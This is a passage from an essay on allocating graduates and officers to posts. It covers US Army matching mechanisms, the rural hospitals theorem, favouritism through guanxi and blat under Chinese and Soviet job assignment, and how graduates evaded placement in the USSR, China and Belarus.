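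West Point's leaders saw the danger and tried to help with a trial run. They collected provisional lists a month before the final ones, ran the procedure on them, and showed cadets the result six days before the deadline. An Army official defended this as transparent but added, "I just don't know what 21-year-olds will do with that information." One cadet complained that the trial run "just created chaos" and had panicked people into volunteering. In a survey that 98 per cent of the class answered, others wrote that they had to "play games" to avoid a branch they did not want, or that they could not tell whether trying for a popular branch would hurt their chances of getting their next choice.

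### How the replacement removes the incentive

For the class of 2021, the Army adopted a version of the cumulative offer mechanism, which it had previously turned down. Cadets now rank combinations of a branch and a length of service. A cadet might rank aviation for five years first, then infantry for five years, then aviation for eight.

The computer again works through the lists as a series of applications. Each branch fills its ordinary places with the highest-priority applicants who asked for the normal term, then fills the remaining places using the priority for longer service. A rejected cadet moves on to the next combination on her list, which may be the same branch with more years. The branch reconsiders all the offers it has received so far, hence the word "cumulative".

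The fourth-ranked cadet from the first example now asks for the branch for five years and provisionally gets the last place. If nobody below her offers eight years, she keeps it and serves five. If the fifth cadet offers eight, the branch drops her five-year request and the computer moves to the next item on her list. If that is the same branch for eight years, she wins the place back because she outranks the fifth cadet. The computer offers the extra years for her only when five are not enough, so she no longer has to guess whether to offer them.

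Greenberg and colleagues prove that this is the only procedure based on such lists that meets five conditions. It never gives cadets an assignment they would refuse, never leaves a place empty while an unassigned cadet wants it for the normal term, and never gives a cadet a place in a branch on terms that someone with higher priority there would have preferred to her own assignment. It also follows the Army's rules on how much an offer of longer service should count, and it is strategy-proof. The proof takes the Army's priorities as given, so it doesn't establish whether a cadet willing to serve longer should displace a better one.

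The Army had worried that the longer lists would confuse people, but in the survey of the class of 2020 only 5 per cent did not understand the question. Ranking branches and terms together was preferred by 50 per cent and the old form by 21 per cent, while 24 per cent did not mind. A draft of *Redesigning the US Army's Branching Process* (2023) reports that the Army's factions disagreed about merit, talent and retention but all thought that cadets should not have to gamble over their branch. *Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez, 2023) compares this kind of reform to surgery that removes only the diseased part. The change was easier to accept because it left the argument about priorities alone.

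If cadets have no reason to adapt their lists to the rules, the Army can also test other rules on the same lists before using them. With the lists of the class of 2021, 44 cadets would have owed extra years of service under the old limit of 25 per cent and the 2020 treatment of volunteers. The Army raised the limit to 35 per cent and let volunteers with a medium or high rating go ahead of everyone who had not volunteered, which raises the number to 68 on the same lists. The 24 additional cadets would owe 72 more years in total. The branches refused to extend the same advantage to cadets with a low rating.

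The next year the Army used the procedure for more than 3,000 cadets from the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains officers at civilian universities.

### What a high first-choice rate means

In December 2025 the Army announced the results for the class of 2026. *Talent-Based Branching* (Lincoln 2025), an article by an officer in the Army's personnel directorate, reports that over 3,800 new officers from West Point and ROTC were joining 17 branches, with an "almost 90 percent match" to their top preferences. Lincoln does not say whether "top" means the first choice or one of the first few.

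The faulty procedure had produced almost the same figure. According to *West Point Holds First Branch Night Under Army’s New Talent-Management System*, a report by MOAA, an association of military officers, 88 per cent of the class of 2020 received their top choice. The two groups differ, since the earlier figure covers only West Point. Even so, a first-choice rate reveals little about a procedure that gives people reasons to misreport their preferences. Boston's schools once placed most children in the school their parents had ranked first, because many parents had learned not to rank a popular school first.

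Cadets' preferences also change before they hand in their lists. They now take tests that produce a personal list of the branches that suit them best, and they can revise their choices after seeing it. They also know how each branch has rated them. A cadet who learns that the cyber branch rated her low may honestly come to prefer signals. This feedback can be useful advice, but it raises the share of cadets who get their first choice even if the matching itself has not improved.

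### The officer marketplace

Officers who already have a branch change jobs every few years, and the Army moves more than 14,000 of them a year. It has used an online marketplace for this since 2017, though units took little part until the round that opened in October 2019. The marketplace is split into many markets, such as one for infantry captains. Officers rank the jobs in their market, units rank the officers, and both can change their lists until the market closes, six to eight weeks after it opens.

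For the 2019 round, Davis and colleagues persuaded the Army to run an experiment with 9,577 officers in 115 markets. In randomly chosen markets, the Army used deferred acceptance, with officers applying and units holding or rejecting them. In the others, personnel officers called career managers matched people by hand, as before. They were supposed to consider both sides' lists and match any officer and unit that had ranked each other first.

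Career managers who used the algorithm made about a third fewer changes and finished 3.4 days sooner. The algorithm also reduced the share of officers with a legitimate grievance from 9.6 per cent to 6.4. Officers had a legitimate grievance if they preferred a job to their own and its unit had ranked them above the person it got. The share would have fallen further if managers had always followed the algorithm, but some did not use it, and others overruled it to meet the Army's requirements.

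The effects on careers were small. In the first year, 5.5 per cent of officers in the algorithm's markets left the Army, compared with 6.6 per cent elsewhere, but the difference had almost disappeared a year later. Performance ratings and promotions did not change on average. But where the career manager was new, the algorithm improved first-year retention and promotion, which suggests that it could replace some of the experience a new manager lacked.

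The results were modest partly because many officers and units had already made their own arrangements. They could talk freely while the market was open, and in about 45 per cent of matches in both groups, the officer and the unit had put each other first. Some of these pairs surely just liked each other. To find out how many had made deals, Davis and colleagues looked at units that had advertised several identical jobs as separate listings. An officer who wants to join such a unit has no reason to prefer one listing to another, so if nobody had talked, officers should have picked among them at random. Over 90 per cent of these officers picked the listing on which the unit had put them first, more than twice the rate expected by chance.

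Deals like these show coordination, but not necessarily dishonesty. The evidence of dishonesty comes from surveys. When officers learned their results, 31 per cent of respondents admitted that the job they ranked first was not the one they most wanted. While the market was still open, over half of the officers in the markets without the algorithm admitted moving a job up their list because units could see whether an officer had ranked them in the top tenth of the list.

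Deferred acceptance makes such lies pointless only if the units' rankings do not depend on the preferences officers report. Davis and colleagues show this with three officers and three jobs. All the officers prefer job A to B and B to C. The units offering A and C rank the officers at random, while the unit offering B favours anyone who ranks it first. Suppose the jobs are worth 10, 8 and 0 to each officer. If all three are honest, each has an equal chance of getting each job, which is worth 6 on average. An officer who ranks B first while the others remain honest is certain to get it, which is worth 8.

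Cadets at West Point have less to gain from such a promise. The branches settle their ratings before the cadets submit their lists, so a cadet can tell every interviewer that theirs is her favourite branch and then rank the branches honestly. In the officer marketplace, the unit can change its ranking until the last day and will find out if the officer has broken a promise. The officer may also have to work with the unit's members later. The order in which the two sides commit seems to matter as much as the algorithm.

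The Army adopted deferred acceptance in all these markets after the experiment and was still using it according to the August 2025 revision of the paper. Before the 2021 round, it also made everyone agree not to ask the other side about its rankings. The share of mutual first choices was still higher in the later rounds than in 2019, and most officers who answered the surveys admitted changing their lists to get a mutual first choice. In the markets that had used the algorithm from the start, the share of respondents whose listed first choice was not their true one went from 30 per cent in 2019 to 46 per cent in 2020 and 38 per cent in 2021. The wording of the question changed each year, so these figures do not establish a trend, but they are not evidence that officers learned to trust the procedure.

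### Posts that nobody wants

Even with honest lists, a procedure of this kind cannot fill every post. Under the matching system used by American hospitals, rural hospitals often failed to fill their training posts, and some people suspected that a different algorithm would help them. The economist Alvin Roth proved in 1986 that it would not, as long as the results were stable.

A matching is stable if nobody has a match they would rather refuse, and no person and employer would both prefer each other to what they have. By the rural hospitals theorem, if nobody is indifferent between two options, every stable matching places the same people and fills the same number of posts at each employer. An employer left with vacancies in one stable matching gets the same people in all of them.

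Suppose two doctors, Anna and Boris, can choose among a city, a town and a remote clinic, each with one post. Both rank the clinic last but would accept it. Anna likes the city best and Boris the town, while the city hospital prefers Boris and the town hospital prefers Anna. There are two stable matchings. One gives both doctors their first choice, and the other gives both hospitals theirs. The algorithm determines which one occurs. The clinic is empty in both, because sending a doctor there would leave the city or town post vacant, and both the doctor and that hospital would rather fill the vacancy.

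The general proof, for employers with one post each, works by counting. There is always a stable matching that every applicant likes at least as well as any other stable matching, and that employers like least. Everyone who has a post in another stable matching must also have one in the applicants' favourite, or they would like the favourite less. Every post filled in the applicants' favourite must also be filled in the other matching, since employers like the other at least as well. So the applicants' favourite places at least as many people as the other, and the other fills at least as many posts. Since the number of people placed always equals the number of posts filled, the two matchings must place the same people and fill the same posts.

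Despite the theorem, an authority can still fill the clinic by other means, such as closing the town post. The US Army does something similar in its officer marketplace. Each market has at least as many jobs as officers, so headquarters removes jobs before the matching until the numbers are equal. It also adds any jobs an officer left unranked to the bottom of that officer's list. Every remaining job is then filled. By removing jobs, headquarters chooses which units will go short before the algorithm assigns officers to the unpopular posts. Closing posts in popular places leaves work there undone, even though people were willing to do it.

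If too few people want a post, the authority has to change what people want or take away their right to refuse. Higher pay is the obvious way to make a remote post more attractive, but the authority usually has to give the increase to everyone there. Suppose a region has 20 clinic posts and can fill 15 of them at $5,000 a month. Raising the pay to $6,000 fills the rest, but the monthly bill goes from $75,000 to $120,000. Each of the five extra doctors therefore costs $9,000, because the other 15 also get the raise. The authority could save money by paying each doctor only the supplement needed to recruit them, but doctors who are asked how much they need have an incentive to name a higher figure. In 2003 the US Navy began to address this by having sailors bid against each other for extra pay in hard-to-fill posts, which works only where several people are interested.

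An authority can also offer a shorter term, the reverse of what West Point did for its popular branches. This needs no increase in pay, but it raises the cost of training per year of work. West Point graduates of 2018 who left without serving had to repay $236,052 for their education, which is about $47,000 a year over five years of service and about $79,000 a year over three. With three-year terms, the Army would have to train two thirds more officers to keep the same number of posts filled. Newcomers would also hold the remote post more often, with fewer colleagues nearby to ask for help.

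Compulsion looks cheapest because most of the burden falls on the people who are sent and does not appear in any budget. The authority still has to choose whom to send, and if it picks those who mind least, people will exaggerate how much they mind. Assigning by order of merit avoids that problem but sends the weakest graduates to the places with the least supervision. A lottery is fairer, but unless the authority asks for volunteers first, it ignores the few people who would have gone willingly.

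People can also refuse and accept a penalty. Between 5 and 10 per cent of West Point graduates over the past two decades have not completed their service, some for medical reasons. The Soviet state could threaten its graduates with far more than a bill, but many still never arrived at the remote posts it assigned them.

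## Connections, favours and the officials in between

Before the authorities had decided anything, graduates who feared a bad post, or their parents, could approach the person who filled in the list. The Chinese word for such personal ties is *guanxi*, and the Russian word for getting things through them is *blat*. People used such ties to get scarce goods, flats and hospital beds as well as jobs.

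### What a place on the list was worth

In a labour market, an employer in an unpopular town usually has to pay more, and one in the capital can pay less. China's wage grid largely prevented this, so a chemist earned about the same in Beijing as in Gansu. Whoever got the Beijing post also got the right to live there and better schools, libraries and hospitals, often for life. A class adviser could not openly sell such a post but could give it as a favour.

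The adviser risked very little by doing someone a favour. The ministry got thirty chemists into thirty posts no matter which of them went to Beijing, and nobody could show afterwards that the adviser had chosen wrongly.

Some advisers also knew which jobs each student wanted most. Two of the scientists and engineers Hammond interviewed said that advisers might announce the openings and let students name two or three they wanted. The best posts often went to students on good terms with the adviser, which is why the top graduate in a class of 120 did not get one.

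Graduates who expected favouritism considered it when deciding what to ask for. One engineer preferred her home town, Shanghai, to Beijing because she thought she could not compete with the children of important people in the capital. An official who saw only her preference would have assumed she was attached to her home town.

Assignments were hard to change once the list was out. At one interviewee's university, about a third of the graduates tried as soon as they heard, and very few succeeded. Anyone with useful connections had presumably used them earlier.

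### Schools that charged and employers that refused

Many Chinese universities needed money for research, and employers were short of graduates. One engineer told Hammond that some schools demanded money from a work unit before assigning it any graduates. The press described a more respectable arrangement, in which schools guaranteed graduates to units that gave the schools financial support.

The two are hard to separate. A factory that pays for a laboratory and then receives engineers who trained in it has arguably paid for their training. But a poor county could not make such payments. This may be one reason too few graduates reached the interior in 1985, when schools and employers arranged most placements between themselves. Another possible reason is that the schools gave more weight to what students wanted.

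After graduates had started work, the leaders of their work units controlled whether they could leave. A transfer between two state units needed the consent of both, and leaders who hoarded staff had reason to refuse. Many people did not ask. One man with a medical degree did manual work in a factory for two years in the 1970s and never requested a better position, because he was certain that his leaders would refuse. Graduate study was another way to leave, since people who finished a higher degree went back into the assignment system and got a new unit, but leaders could refuse them permission to apply.

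Foreign companies had the same difficulty. Xerox's joint venture in Shanghai struggled to hire 200 technicians and managers because state employers would not release many of the best candidates. According to official statistics, only about 4 per cent of China's scientific and technical staff moved in 1985, twice the share in 1983.

Because leaders could refuse, people sought their consent as a favour. Hammond found that people who moved to a better place against the state's wishes usually had a personal tie to a leader in their unit or to someone higher up. One interviewee from Shanghai guessed that 80 per cent of the scientists and engineers sent from the big coastal cities to the interior and the countryside eventually returned. He said that returning took a year or two with good connections and should not take anyone more than ten.

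That figure is one man's impression, drawn largely from friends with families in Shanghai. But even if the true share was half as large, connections were undoing much of what the state had achieved through assignment. The state had given leaders power over transfers partly to control where people went, and some leaders used that power to let people go home.

### Influence on Soviet commissions

The evidence on Soviet graduates consists mostly of recollections. Alena Ledeneva, a sociologist who interviewed Russians about *blat* in the 1990s, noticed that people used the word for what others did and described their own dealings as helping a friend. A survey that asked Soviet graduates directly whether they had used *blat* would therefore have missed much of it.

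A Soviet commission probably had less freedom to do favours on the day of assignment than a Chinese adviser. Where students went before the commission in order of marks, everyone would have noticed if a weak student got the only post in Leningrad. A favour was also worth less because the assignment lasted only three years, although a residence permit for a big city could be worth far more than the job.

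Families therefore did better to act before the commission met. A parent with a friend at a research institute might get the institute to request the graduate by name. Others looked for a doctor who would certify an illness, or an official who would let the graduate find work independently. Some graduates arranged sham marriages for the same purpose. In 1975, 15 per cent of graduates could find their own jobs, and some of them may have got permission through favours.

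### Who helped whom in Tianjin

Much better evidence comes from Tianjin, a large industrial city near Beijing, where the sociologist Yanjie Bian surveyed about a thousand urban workers of all kinds, not only graduates, in 1988. Bian explains in *Guanxi and the Allocation of Urban Jobs in China* (1994) that he left the word *guanxi* out of the questionnaire because the Party opposed getting jobs by the "back door". He instead asked respondents about the person who had given the most help or influence in getting their first job. Respondents were unlikely to mention contacts who had tried and failed, so the survey probably understates how often people used connections.

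People who had started work before the communists took power in 1949 were the most likely to report such help. The share was much higher among those who started in 1977–88 than among those who started during the Cultural Revolution. Bian attributes this rise to reforms that moved decisions to lower levels. Contacts mattered even more to people changing jobs, 82.3 per cent of whom used one in 1977–88.

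Bian's *Bringing strong ties back in* (1997) then looked at who the helpers were. Sociologists call ties between close people, such as relatives or good friends, strong and ties between acquaintances weak. Tianjin's workers got jobs through strong ties more often than through weak ones. Some knew the helper directly, while others reached the helper through a go-between, who was usually close to both sides. Those who used a go-between were more likely to get a better job.

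Suppose a lathe operator's daughter wants to work in a bank. Her father knows nobody at the labour bureau, but his brother served in the army with an official there. The uncle can ask because he and the official are old friends. The official can agree because he trusts the uncle to keep quiet and return the favour one day. He would not take that risk for a stranger.

A go-between was useful because most people's relatives and close friends had no more influence than they did themselves. In a 1985 survey in Tianjin, Bian and the sociologist Nan Lin had found that closer contacts tended to be less well placed. A few people in the 1988 survey who used go-betweens never learned who had ultimately helped them.

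This does not prove that go-betweens produced the better jobs. Families may have used a go-between only when they wanted a good job, and asked an uncle directly when they just wanted a place in his workshop. Among people who changed jobs, Bian also found no sign that connections helped officials and Party members more than anyone else.

Some family help was also official. About 12 million Chinese workers retired between 1978 and 1983, and retirees' children took 80 per cent of the vacant posts under a scheme that let a child replace a parent. That scheme and the internal recruitment of employees' children supplied nearly half of all new workers from 1978 to 1987. Outsiders lost these jobs just as they would have if someone had bribed the labour bureau, though no official had done anything wrong.

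### Information and influence

The findings from Tianjin were surprising because the best-known research on job contacts had reached the opposite conclusion. In 1973 the American sociologist Mark Granovetter reported on 54 professionals and managers in a Boston suburb who had found their jobs through someone they knew. Only 17 per cent had been in frequent contact with that person. Granovetter argued that close friends tend to hear of the same vacancies, while acquaintances move in other circles and hear of different ones.

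An acquaintance loses little by mentioning a vacancy, but in Tianjin that information was not much use because job seekers could not simply apply. They needed an official to break Party policy by choosing them over someone else. People do that for those they trust or owe something to, which explains why strong ties mattered more than acquaintances.

DiTomaso and Bian (2018), in *The Structure of Labor Markets in the US and China*, point out that American contacts also vouch for people and sometimes hire them outright. They estimate that connections matter for two thirds to three quarters of job seekers in both countries. Bian and Ang (1997), in *Guanxi networks and job mobility in China and Singapore*, found that strong ties led to jobs more often than weak ones in Singapore too, although Singapore has a labour market. They attribute this to customs of exchange that China and Singapore share.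 State assignment therefore cannot fully explain why people in Tianjin relied on those close to them.

Favouritism under state assignment still differs from the American kind in who bears the loss. An American business owner who hires a friend's lazy nephew loses money, and the better candidate can apply elsewhere. A Chinese labour official who did a similar favour lost nothing, and the person passed over might have no other state employer to try.

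### Whether assignment made connections matter more

Assignment seems at first to have made connections less important. Li and Tian (2020), in *Guanxi and Job Mobility in the Socialist Transformation*, studied tobacco workers' applications to the trade union federation in Wuhu, China. Before the socialist transformation, workers needed connections, especially relatives, to get good jobs. After the state set up job assignment in the early 1950s, connections counted for much less. Young people and women gained most, because they had lacked the right connections.

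These workers were writing to an official body, so they had reason to be more open about favours under the old order than under the new one. But Bian's survey of different people in another city, more than thirty years later, also found that connections had mattered most before 1949. This makes Li and Tian's conclusion more believable, at least for the early years.

The use of connections then grew as the state gave up assigning jobs. Bian and Huang (2015), in *The guanxi influence on occupational attainment in urban China*, report that the share of job seekers who used them rose from 40 per cent in 1978 to 80 per cent in 1999. DiTomaso and Bian give somewhat different figures that also show a large rise, from 46 per cent in 1978 to 80 per cent in 2009. Bian (2018), in *The Prevalence and the Increasing Significance of Guanxi*, reviews a long dispute over whether market reform strengthened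 or weakened connections, and argues that people rely on them most when competition is strong and the rules are unsettled.

A doubling in the use of connections does not mean that favouritism doubled, because the surveys count a cousin who passed on news of a vacancy along with one who pressured an official. Such news became useful once people could apply for jobs themselves. Bian and Huang, who separated the two kinds of help, found that people who had benefited from influence were more satisfied with their jobs than those who had received only information, and in 1992–99 were better able to get jobs that depended on soft skills. Employers may have found it easier to do favours when filling these jobs because soft skills are hard to test.

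Shen and Xu's *Institutions and individual strategies* comes closest to isolating what happened inside the assignment system. It uses a 2003 survey of 5,894 urban adults across China and groups people by whether they got an assigned job through the state's formal procedure, got one with the help of contacts, or found work on the market. The table, calculated from the paper's regression results for people who were not Party members, shows how the odds changed compared with people who started work before 1979. It allows for differences in schooling, region, age, sex and family background.

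| Started work | Odds of an assigned job through contacts rather than formal procedure | Odds of a market job rather than an assigned job by formal procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1979 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1979–91 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 1992–97 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 1998–2003 | 4.4 | 24.1 |

Assignment was shrinking quickly, but contacts played a growing part in what remained. The odds that a person had used contacts, rather than the formal procedure alone, were about 6 per cent higher for each extra year of their father's schooling and about 6 per cent lower for each extra year of their own. That looks like favouritism, because it suggests that contacts helped the less educated children of educated fathers. Whether the father belonged to the Party made no clear difference.

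Shen and Xu also interviewed 28 people in three cities. One of them, a university graduate in the inland town of Jiangyou, had tried several times to move to a big city. In 2002 he settled for an internship in a local government department where his father was second in command, and he made his career in local government. The job market in Jiangyou offered him little, so the remaining state posts were worth using connections to get.

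The survey relies on people's own accounts, and its categories probably miss some family advantage. Shen and Xu classed internal recruitment by a state employer as a formal procedure, so a worker hired because a parent worked there would not be counted as having used contacts.

### Recruiters with quotas

Chinese and Soviet graduates sought favours from officials because good posts were scarce. American men facing the draft were in a similar position during the Vietnam War, when a place in the National Guard usually kept them out of combat. By 1968 the Guard had a waiting list of about 100,000. Ben Barnes, a leading Texas politician of the time, later admitted helping the sons of important families get in.

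When an army depends on volunteers, it is the recruiter who needs a favour. He has a monthly quota to fill and helps gather the information used to decide whether an applicant is eligible. If an applicant with asthma doesn't mention it, both get what they want. In the 1970s some recruiters obtained questions from the entrance test and used them to coach weak applicants.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported on malpractice by military recruiters in 2006. Allegations and incidents rose from about 4,400 in the 2004 fiscal year to 6,500 in 2005, when the Iraq war was making recruitment difficult and the Army missed its target. Cases confirmed by the services rose from just over 400 to almost 630, and criminal violations rose from just over 30 to almost 70.

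With roughly 20,000 recruiters, that is about three confirmed cases a year per hundred recruiters. The true number was probably much higher. The services defined and recorded malpractice differently, and an applicant who has benefited from a lie is unlikely to report it. In a Pentagon survey, about a fifth of active-duty recruiters thought irregularities happened frequently.

In 2005 David McSwane, a 17-year-old student journalist in Colorado, tested Army recruiters by falsely telling them that he had dropped out of school and had a drug problem. They encouraged him to get a fake diploma and drove him to buy a product meant to help him pass a drug test. The Army soon suspended recruiting for a day to remind its recruiters of the rules.

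The armed forces have had more success taking decisions away from recruiters than lecturing them. Since 1976 a separate command, whose staff have no recruiting quotas, has run the tests and medical examinations. In 2022 it began checking applicants' electronic medical records instead of relying on what they disclosed. Recruiters complained that this slowed enlistment, which suggests that applicants had been leaving out a good deal.

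### When discretion turns into favouritism

The American economist Robert Klitgaard proposed a rule of thumb in 1988 that corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. The Chinese evidence supports the idea that monopoly alone is not enough to cause corruption. Connections lost much of their importance in Wuhu in the early 1950s, when the state was expanding its control over jobs, and gained importance in Tianjin in the 1980s, when that control was loosening. By then work units and schools made more of the decisions, and an ordinary family was far more likely to know someone there than in a ministry.

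Another explanation is that the early system was new. Its officials did not yet owe favours to local families, and the Party was campaigning hard against corruption. If that was the reason, favours would eventually have become common in a centralised system too. The evidence from Wuhu and Tianjin cannot show which explanation is right, because by the 1980s the system was both older and less centralised.

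A clear standard of merit seems to limit favouritism whether the employer is public or private. DiTomaso and Bian describe research in which private employers were as bound by personal obligations as state officials, but people got jobs through connections less often where employers screened more on merit. Under West Point's old order of merit, the officer who called out the names had no favours to give. But such a rule gives people more reason to put pressure on whoever awards the marks, as Soviet students could do where Komsomol work counted towards their place in the queue.

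Strict rules also prevent officials from using what they know. Chinese advisers knew things about their students that examination marks did not record, which was a good reason to give the advisers some discretion, provided that someone later checked how the graduates were doing. Without such checks, advisers got no more credit for matching people well than for using their discretion to repay a friend.

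## Enforcement and evasion

A graduate without connections could still refuse to go. The Soviet government at first treated refusal as a crime. Later, like the Chinese government, it relied mainly on making it hard for these graduates to live or work anywhere else.

### Penalties and controls

Under the Soviet decree of 1933, as Gateway to Russia explains, graduates broke the law if they failed to report to their posts or found work for themselves. The decree also stopped technical college graduates from putting off work by going straight on to a higher institute, since they first had to spend at least three years in production. In June 1940 the government made it a crime for anyone, graduate or not, to leave a job without permission, punishable by two to four months in prison. It repealed this law in 1956.

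From then on the main control was the ban on hiring recent graduates who lacked official papers. The authorities did not need to look for a missing engineer if every personnel office would turn him away. But a manager who was short of engineers had good reason to hire one without papers. An engineer could also hide his degree and take a manual job, and then the state lost the use of his training.

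Waiting at home for three years was risky. From 1961 Soviet courts could banish people for two to five years for "parasitism", which meant living without socially useful work, and a graduate with no job on record could face this charge. The best-known person they convicted was the poet Joseph Brodsky, in 1964, though he had left school at 15 and was not avoiding an assignment.

The police also controlled who could live in the big cities. Every resident needed a registration stamp (*propiska*), and students from elsewhere had only a temporary one, which expired when they left the student hostel. Graduates could not legally take a job in the city without a permanent stamp, which was very hard to get unless they already had a job there. Marrying a resident allowed them to register at the family's flat.

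China hardly needed courts to enforce job assignments. According to Hammond, the state assigned each person a job only once, and anyone who refused it or quit was effectively shut out of state employment. The work unit also handed out ration coupons for consumer goods and some foods. A graduate who refused a post in the 1970s therefore gave up a wage, housing, medical care and some of the household's rationed goods, and household registration made it hard to move elsewhere.

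In the 1990s, Belarus enforced job assignments by threatening to withhold diplomas. Times Higher Education's *The lure of marrying a man from Minsk* (2000) reports that students of teaching, law and social work had to promise in writing to work where the state sent them or forfeit their diplomas. This threat works only if employers insist on the diploma. Lena Kadushkina, a student at the linguistics university in Minsk, was thinking of giving hers up if a private firm offered her a good enough job, since otherwise she might have to teach for two years in her small home town. A firm that needed someone with good English might not care about the certificate. Medical students did not have this option because they could not practise without a degree.

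Governments can also charge people for leaving. Skachkova describes Russian training contracts under which students who break their promise must repay the support they received, plus a fine of twice that sum. A student who had received 100,000 roubles would owe 300,000. An employer that fails to provide the promised job owes the student twice the cost of the support, or 200,000 roubles in this example. This gives employers a reason not to request people they cannot use, which Soviet planners never managed to give them.

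### Graduates who never arrived

In 1985 the Chinese authorities assigned 103 graduates to teach in a mountainous part of Sichuan. Although the State Council had stressed two years earlier that graduates could not reject their assignments, 45 of the 103 (44 per cent) did not turn up.

This was one remote area, and probably one of the worst, so it is weak evidence of the national rate. Many of those who did go to such places later left. Chinese publications of the time described scientists and technicians leaving Guizhou, Gansu, Inner Mongolia and Tibet. A visitor who returned to the Yunnan border region for the first time since 1978 found that many of the specialists sent there had left and the rest were looking for a way to leave.

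Yunnan's governor tried to replace them by sending recruiters to other provinces. The recruiters promised that newcomers would keep their existing household registration, grain ration and seniority, which in effect assured them that they could go home again. Some of the resistance to remote posts evidently came from the fear of never being able to leave, which a Soviet graduate with a three-year term had less reason to feel.

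There seems to be no national count of Soviet graduates who failed to arrive at their assigned jobs. The problem was big enough for the Party and the government to discuss its causes in a joint resolution in 1963, but few people had a reason to measure it. A school met its target once it had assigned all its graduates, and an enterprise that asked for more graduates than it needed might not complain when one never came.

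There also seem to be no reliable national figures on how many teachers and doctors stayed in Soviet villages after their three years, which makes it hard to judge the claim that assignment succeeded in staffing remote places. Suppose a rural clinic has posts for three doctors and the state sends it one graduate a year. If every graduate arrives and leaves after three years, the clinic is always full, but its patients never see a doctor with more than three years' experience. If only 56 per cent arrive, as in Sichuan, the clinic has 1.7 doctors on average, and in some years only one or none.

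### Exemptions, marriages and further study

Soviet graduates who could get permission to find their own work did not need to break the law to avoid assignment. In 1975, 15 per cent of graduates, about 178,000 people, had this permission. Some of them certainly met the rules' conditions by being disabled, pregnant or married to an officer. The statistics do not show how many, because they do not distinguish false medical certificates from true ones.

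Marriage is harder still to classify. A couple who married in their last year might have been pretending, or might have brought forward a wedding they had already planned. The American draft offers an example of the second kind. Until August 1965, local draft boards passed over married men without children. According to the Delaware Gazette, President Lyndon Johnson signed an order at about 3.10 in the afternoon on 26 August that made men who married after midnight liable to the draft, and announced it at about 5. The writer Joan Didion reported that 171 couples married in Las Vegas that night. Few of them can have met that day, but many chose the date because of the draft.

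Further study helped graduates more in China than in the Soviet Union, where it only postponed their assignment. People with higher degrees were so scarce in China that, according to one of Hammond's interviewees, they generally had more say in where they were sent the second time.

Part-time study also kept people out of the Soviet assignment system, but this should not count as evasion, because the government promoted the courses until the mid-1960s.

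### Belarus today

Belarus is the best place to observe such a system. President Alexander Lukashenko brought placement back in the late 1990s, mainly because villages were short of teachers and other professionals. Moladzbel, the youth organisation behind the 2026 report mentioned at the start, has made the fullest recent criticism of the system and wants it to be less coercive.

Under Article 72 of the Education Code, people who study full-time at the state's expense must work for one to five years wherever a placement commission sends them. The same rule applies to fee-paying students who spent more than half of their course in a state-funded place. Part-time and evening students who already work in their field are exempt. Institutions collect employers' requests and draft a plan, but students learn their options only a month before the commission decides.

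The length of service depends on how a student was admitted. The European Students' Union's *Resolution on forced graduate employment and restricted student mobility in Belarus* puts the ordinary duty at up to two years. The National Human Rights Index's *Right to Work* (2025), by the Belarusian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, says that students admitted under "targeted" contracts owe five. The government greatly increased the number of these contracts in 2025, including in medicine. In 2023, officials had also discussed a five-year duty for all graduates, but they did not introduce it in 2024, according to the National Human Rights Index's *Right to Work* (2024). More targeted contracts may achieve nearly the same result with less argument, because each student signs one before starting the course.

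Of the 98,000 people assigned in 2024, 74.4 per cent went to state employers. Moladzbel argues that this keeps labour in the less productive part of the economy. That may be true, but assignment would produce the same figure if its main purpose were to staff schools and hospitals, most of which belong to the state.

State media describe the system very differently. ONT's *Трудоустройство по распределению* (2026), a state television report from 1 August, presents placement as a stress-free way for young people to enter a profession. *Лестница в будущее* (Azanovich, 2026), in the state newspaper *SB. Belarus Segodnya*, calls it a mechanism of stability in an age of turbulence. *«Приносить пользу здесь и сейчас»* (Kurdo, 2026), in the same newspaper, reports that about 60,000 graduates had enthusiastically started their first jobs since the beginning of August.

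The figures of 60,000 and 98,000 come from different years, and the lower one counts only those who started in August. Some graduates go into the army or on to further study first, so the gap does not mean that 38,000 people ran away.

A graduate who refuses an assignment or leaves early must compensate the state. Moladzbel puts the payment at six to twelve months' salary and complains that graduates cannot find out the exact sum until they refuse. Whether this keeps someone in a post depends on what else they could earn. Hanna, a language graduate interviewed in Euroradio's *Recent graduate*, taught in a school for two years and then found work teaching adults for twice the pay. If she could have had that job from the start, she would have earned an extra 24 months' school salary over the two years, leaving her 12 months' salary better off even after the largest payment.

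But she would have needed the money in advance, and few new graduates have savings. The charge is therefore hardest on people from poor families. Moladzbel proposes letting people pay over five to ten years and writing off the debt for vulnerable groups. That would be fairer, but it would make leaving much easier, so a government that depends on the charge to fill rural posts is unlikely to agree.

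Moladzbel also reports that 42.5 per cent of graduates in the Brest region, in the south-west, did not keep their first assigned job. Young people change jobs often in any country, so the figure is less unusual than it may seem. It also matters whether the graduates left before completing their term or afterwards, when the state allows it. Moladzbel wants the government to publish how many graduates remain after one, three and five years, which would resolve much of the disagreement.

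The ways around the system have changed little since Soviet times. Moladzbel lists sham marriages and fictitious jobs among the system's effects. In a fictitious job, presumably, a relative's firm asks for the graduate by name and keeps her on its books while she does something else. In 2000 a student told Times Higher Education that marrying a man from Minsk was a popular way to avoid being sent home, and that about 70 per cent of those studying in the capital had stayed there the year before. That share must include many who came from Minsk or had lawful postings there. Officials had noticed the evasion, and a human rights activist said that they might now send even a pregnant woman to the Gomel region, where fallout from Chernobyl was still a danger.

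Other graduates satisfy the commission with a post they have found themselves. Euroradio's interviews are undated, but they give wages in the currency that Belarus replaced in 2016, so they probably took place by then. Safiya, another language graduate, found a school in Minsk that would take her and left as soon as her two years were up. Yaugen, a programmer, served his term at the company where he had worked as a student, and couldn't see why he had needed an assignment. The official total counts both as placements, although the state had decided very little. The assignment system may have influenced Safiya, who might not have taught otherwise, but it probably didn't influence Yaugen.

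Penalties cannot easily deal with people who turn up but do little work. Natallia, an electrical engineer, went to work at a design institute in Minsk. She worked hard for six months and then "simply came to work". She asked for another post, the authorities refused, and she left after a year and a half. Until then, she would have appeared in the records as a young specialist working in her field. She also recalled that 90 per cent of her classmates who were assigned to jobs in Gomel, where they had studied, stayed in them. If she was right, placements near home or friends may need very little enforcement.

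### Volunteering to avoid the draft

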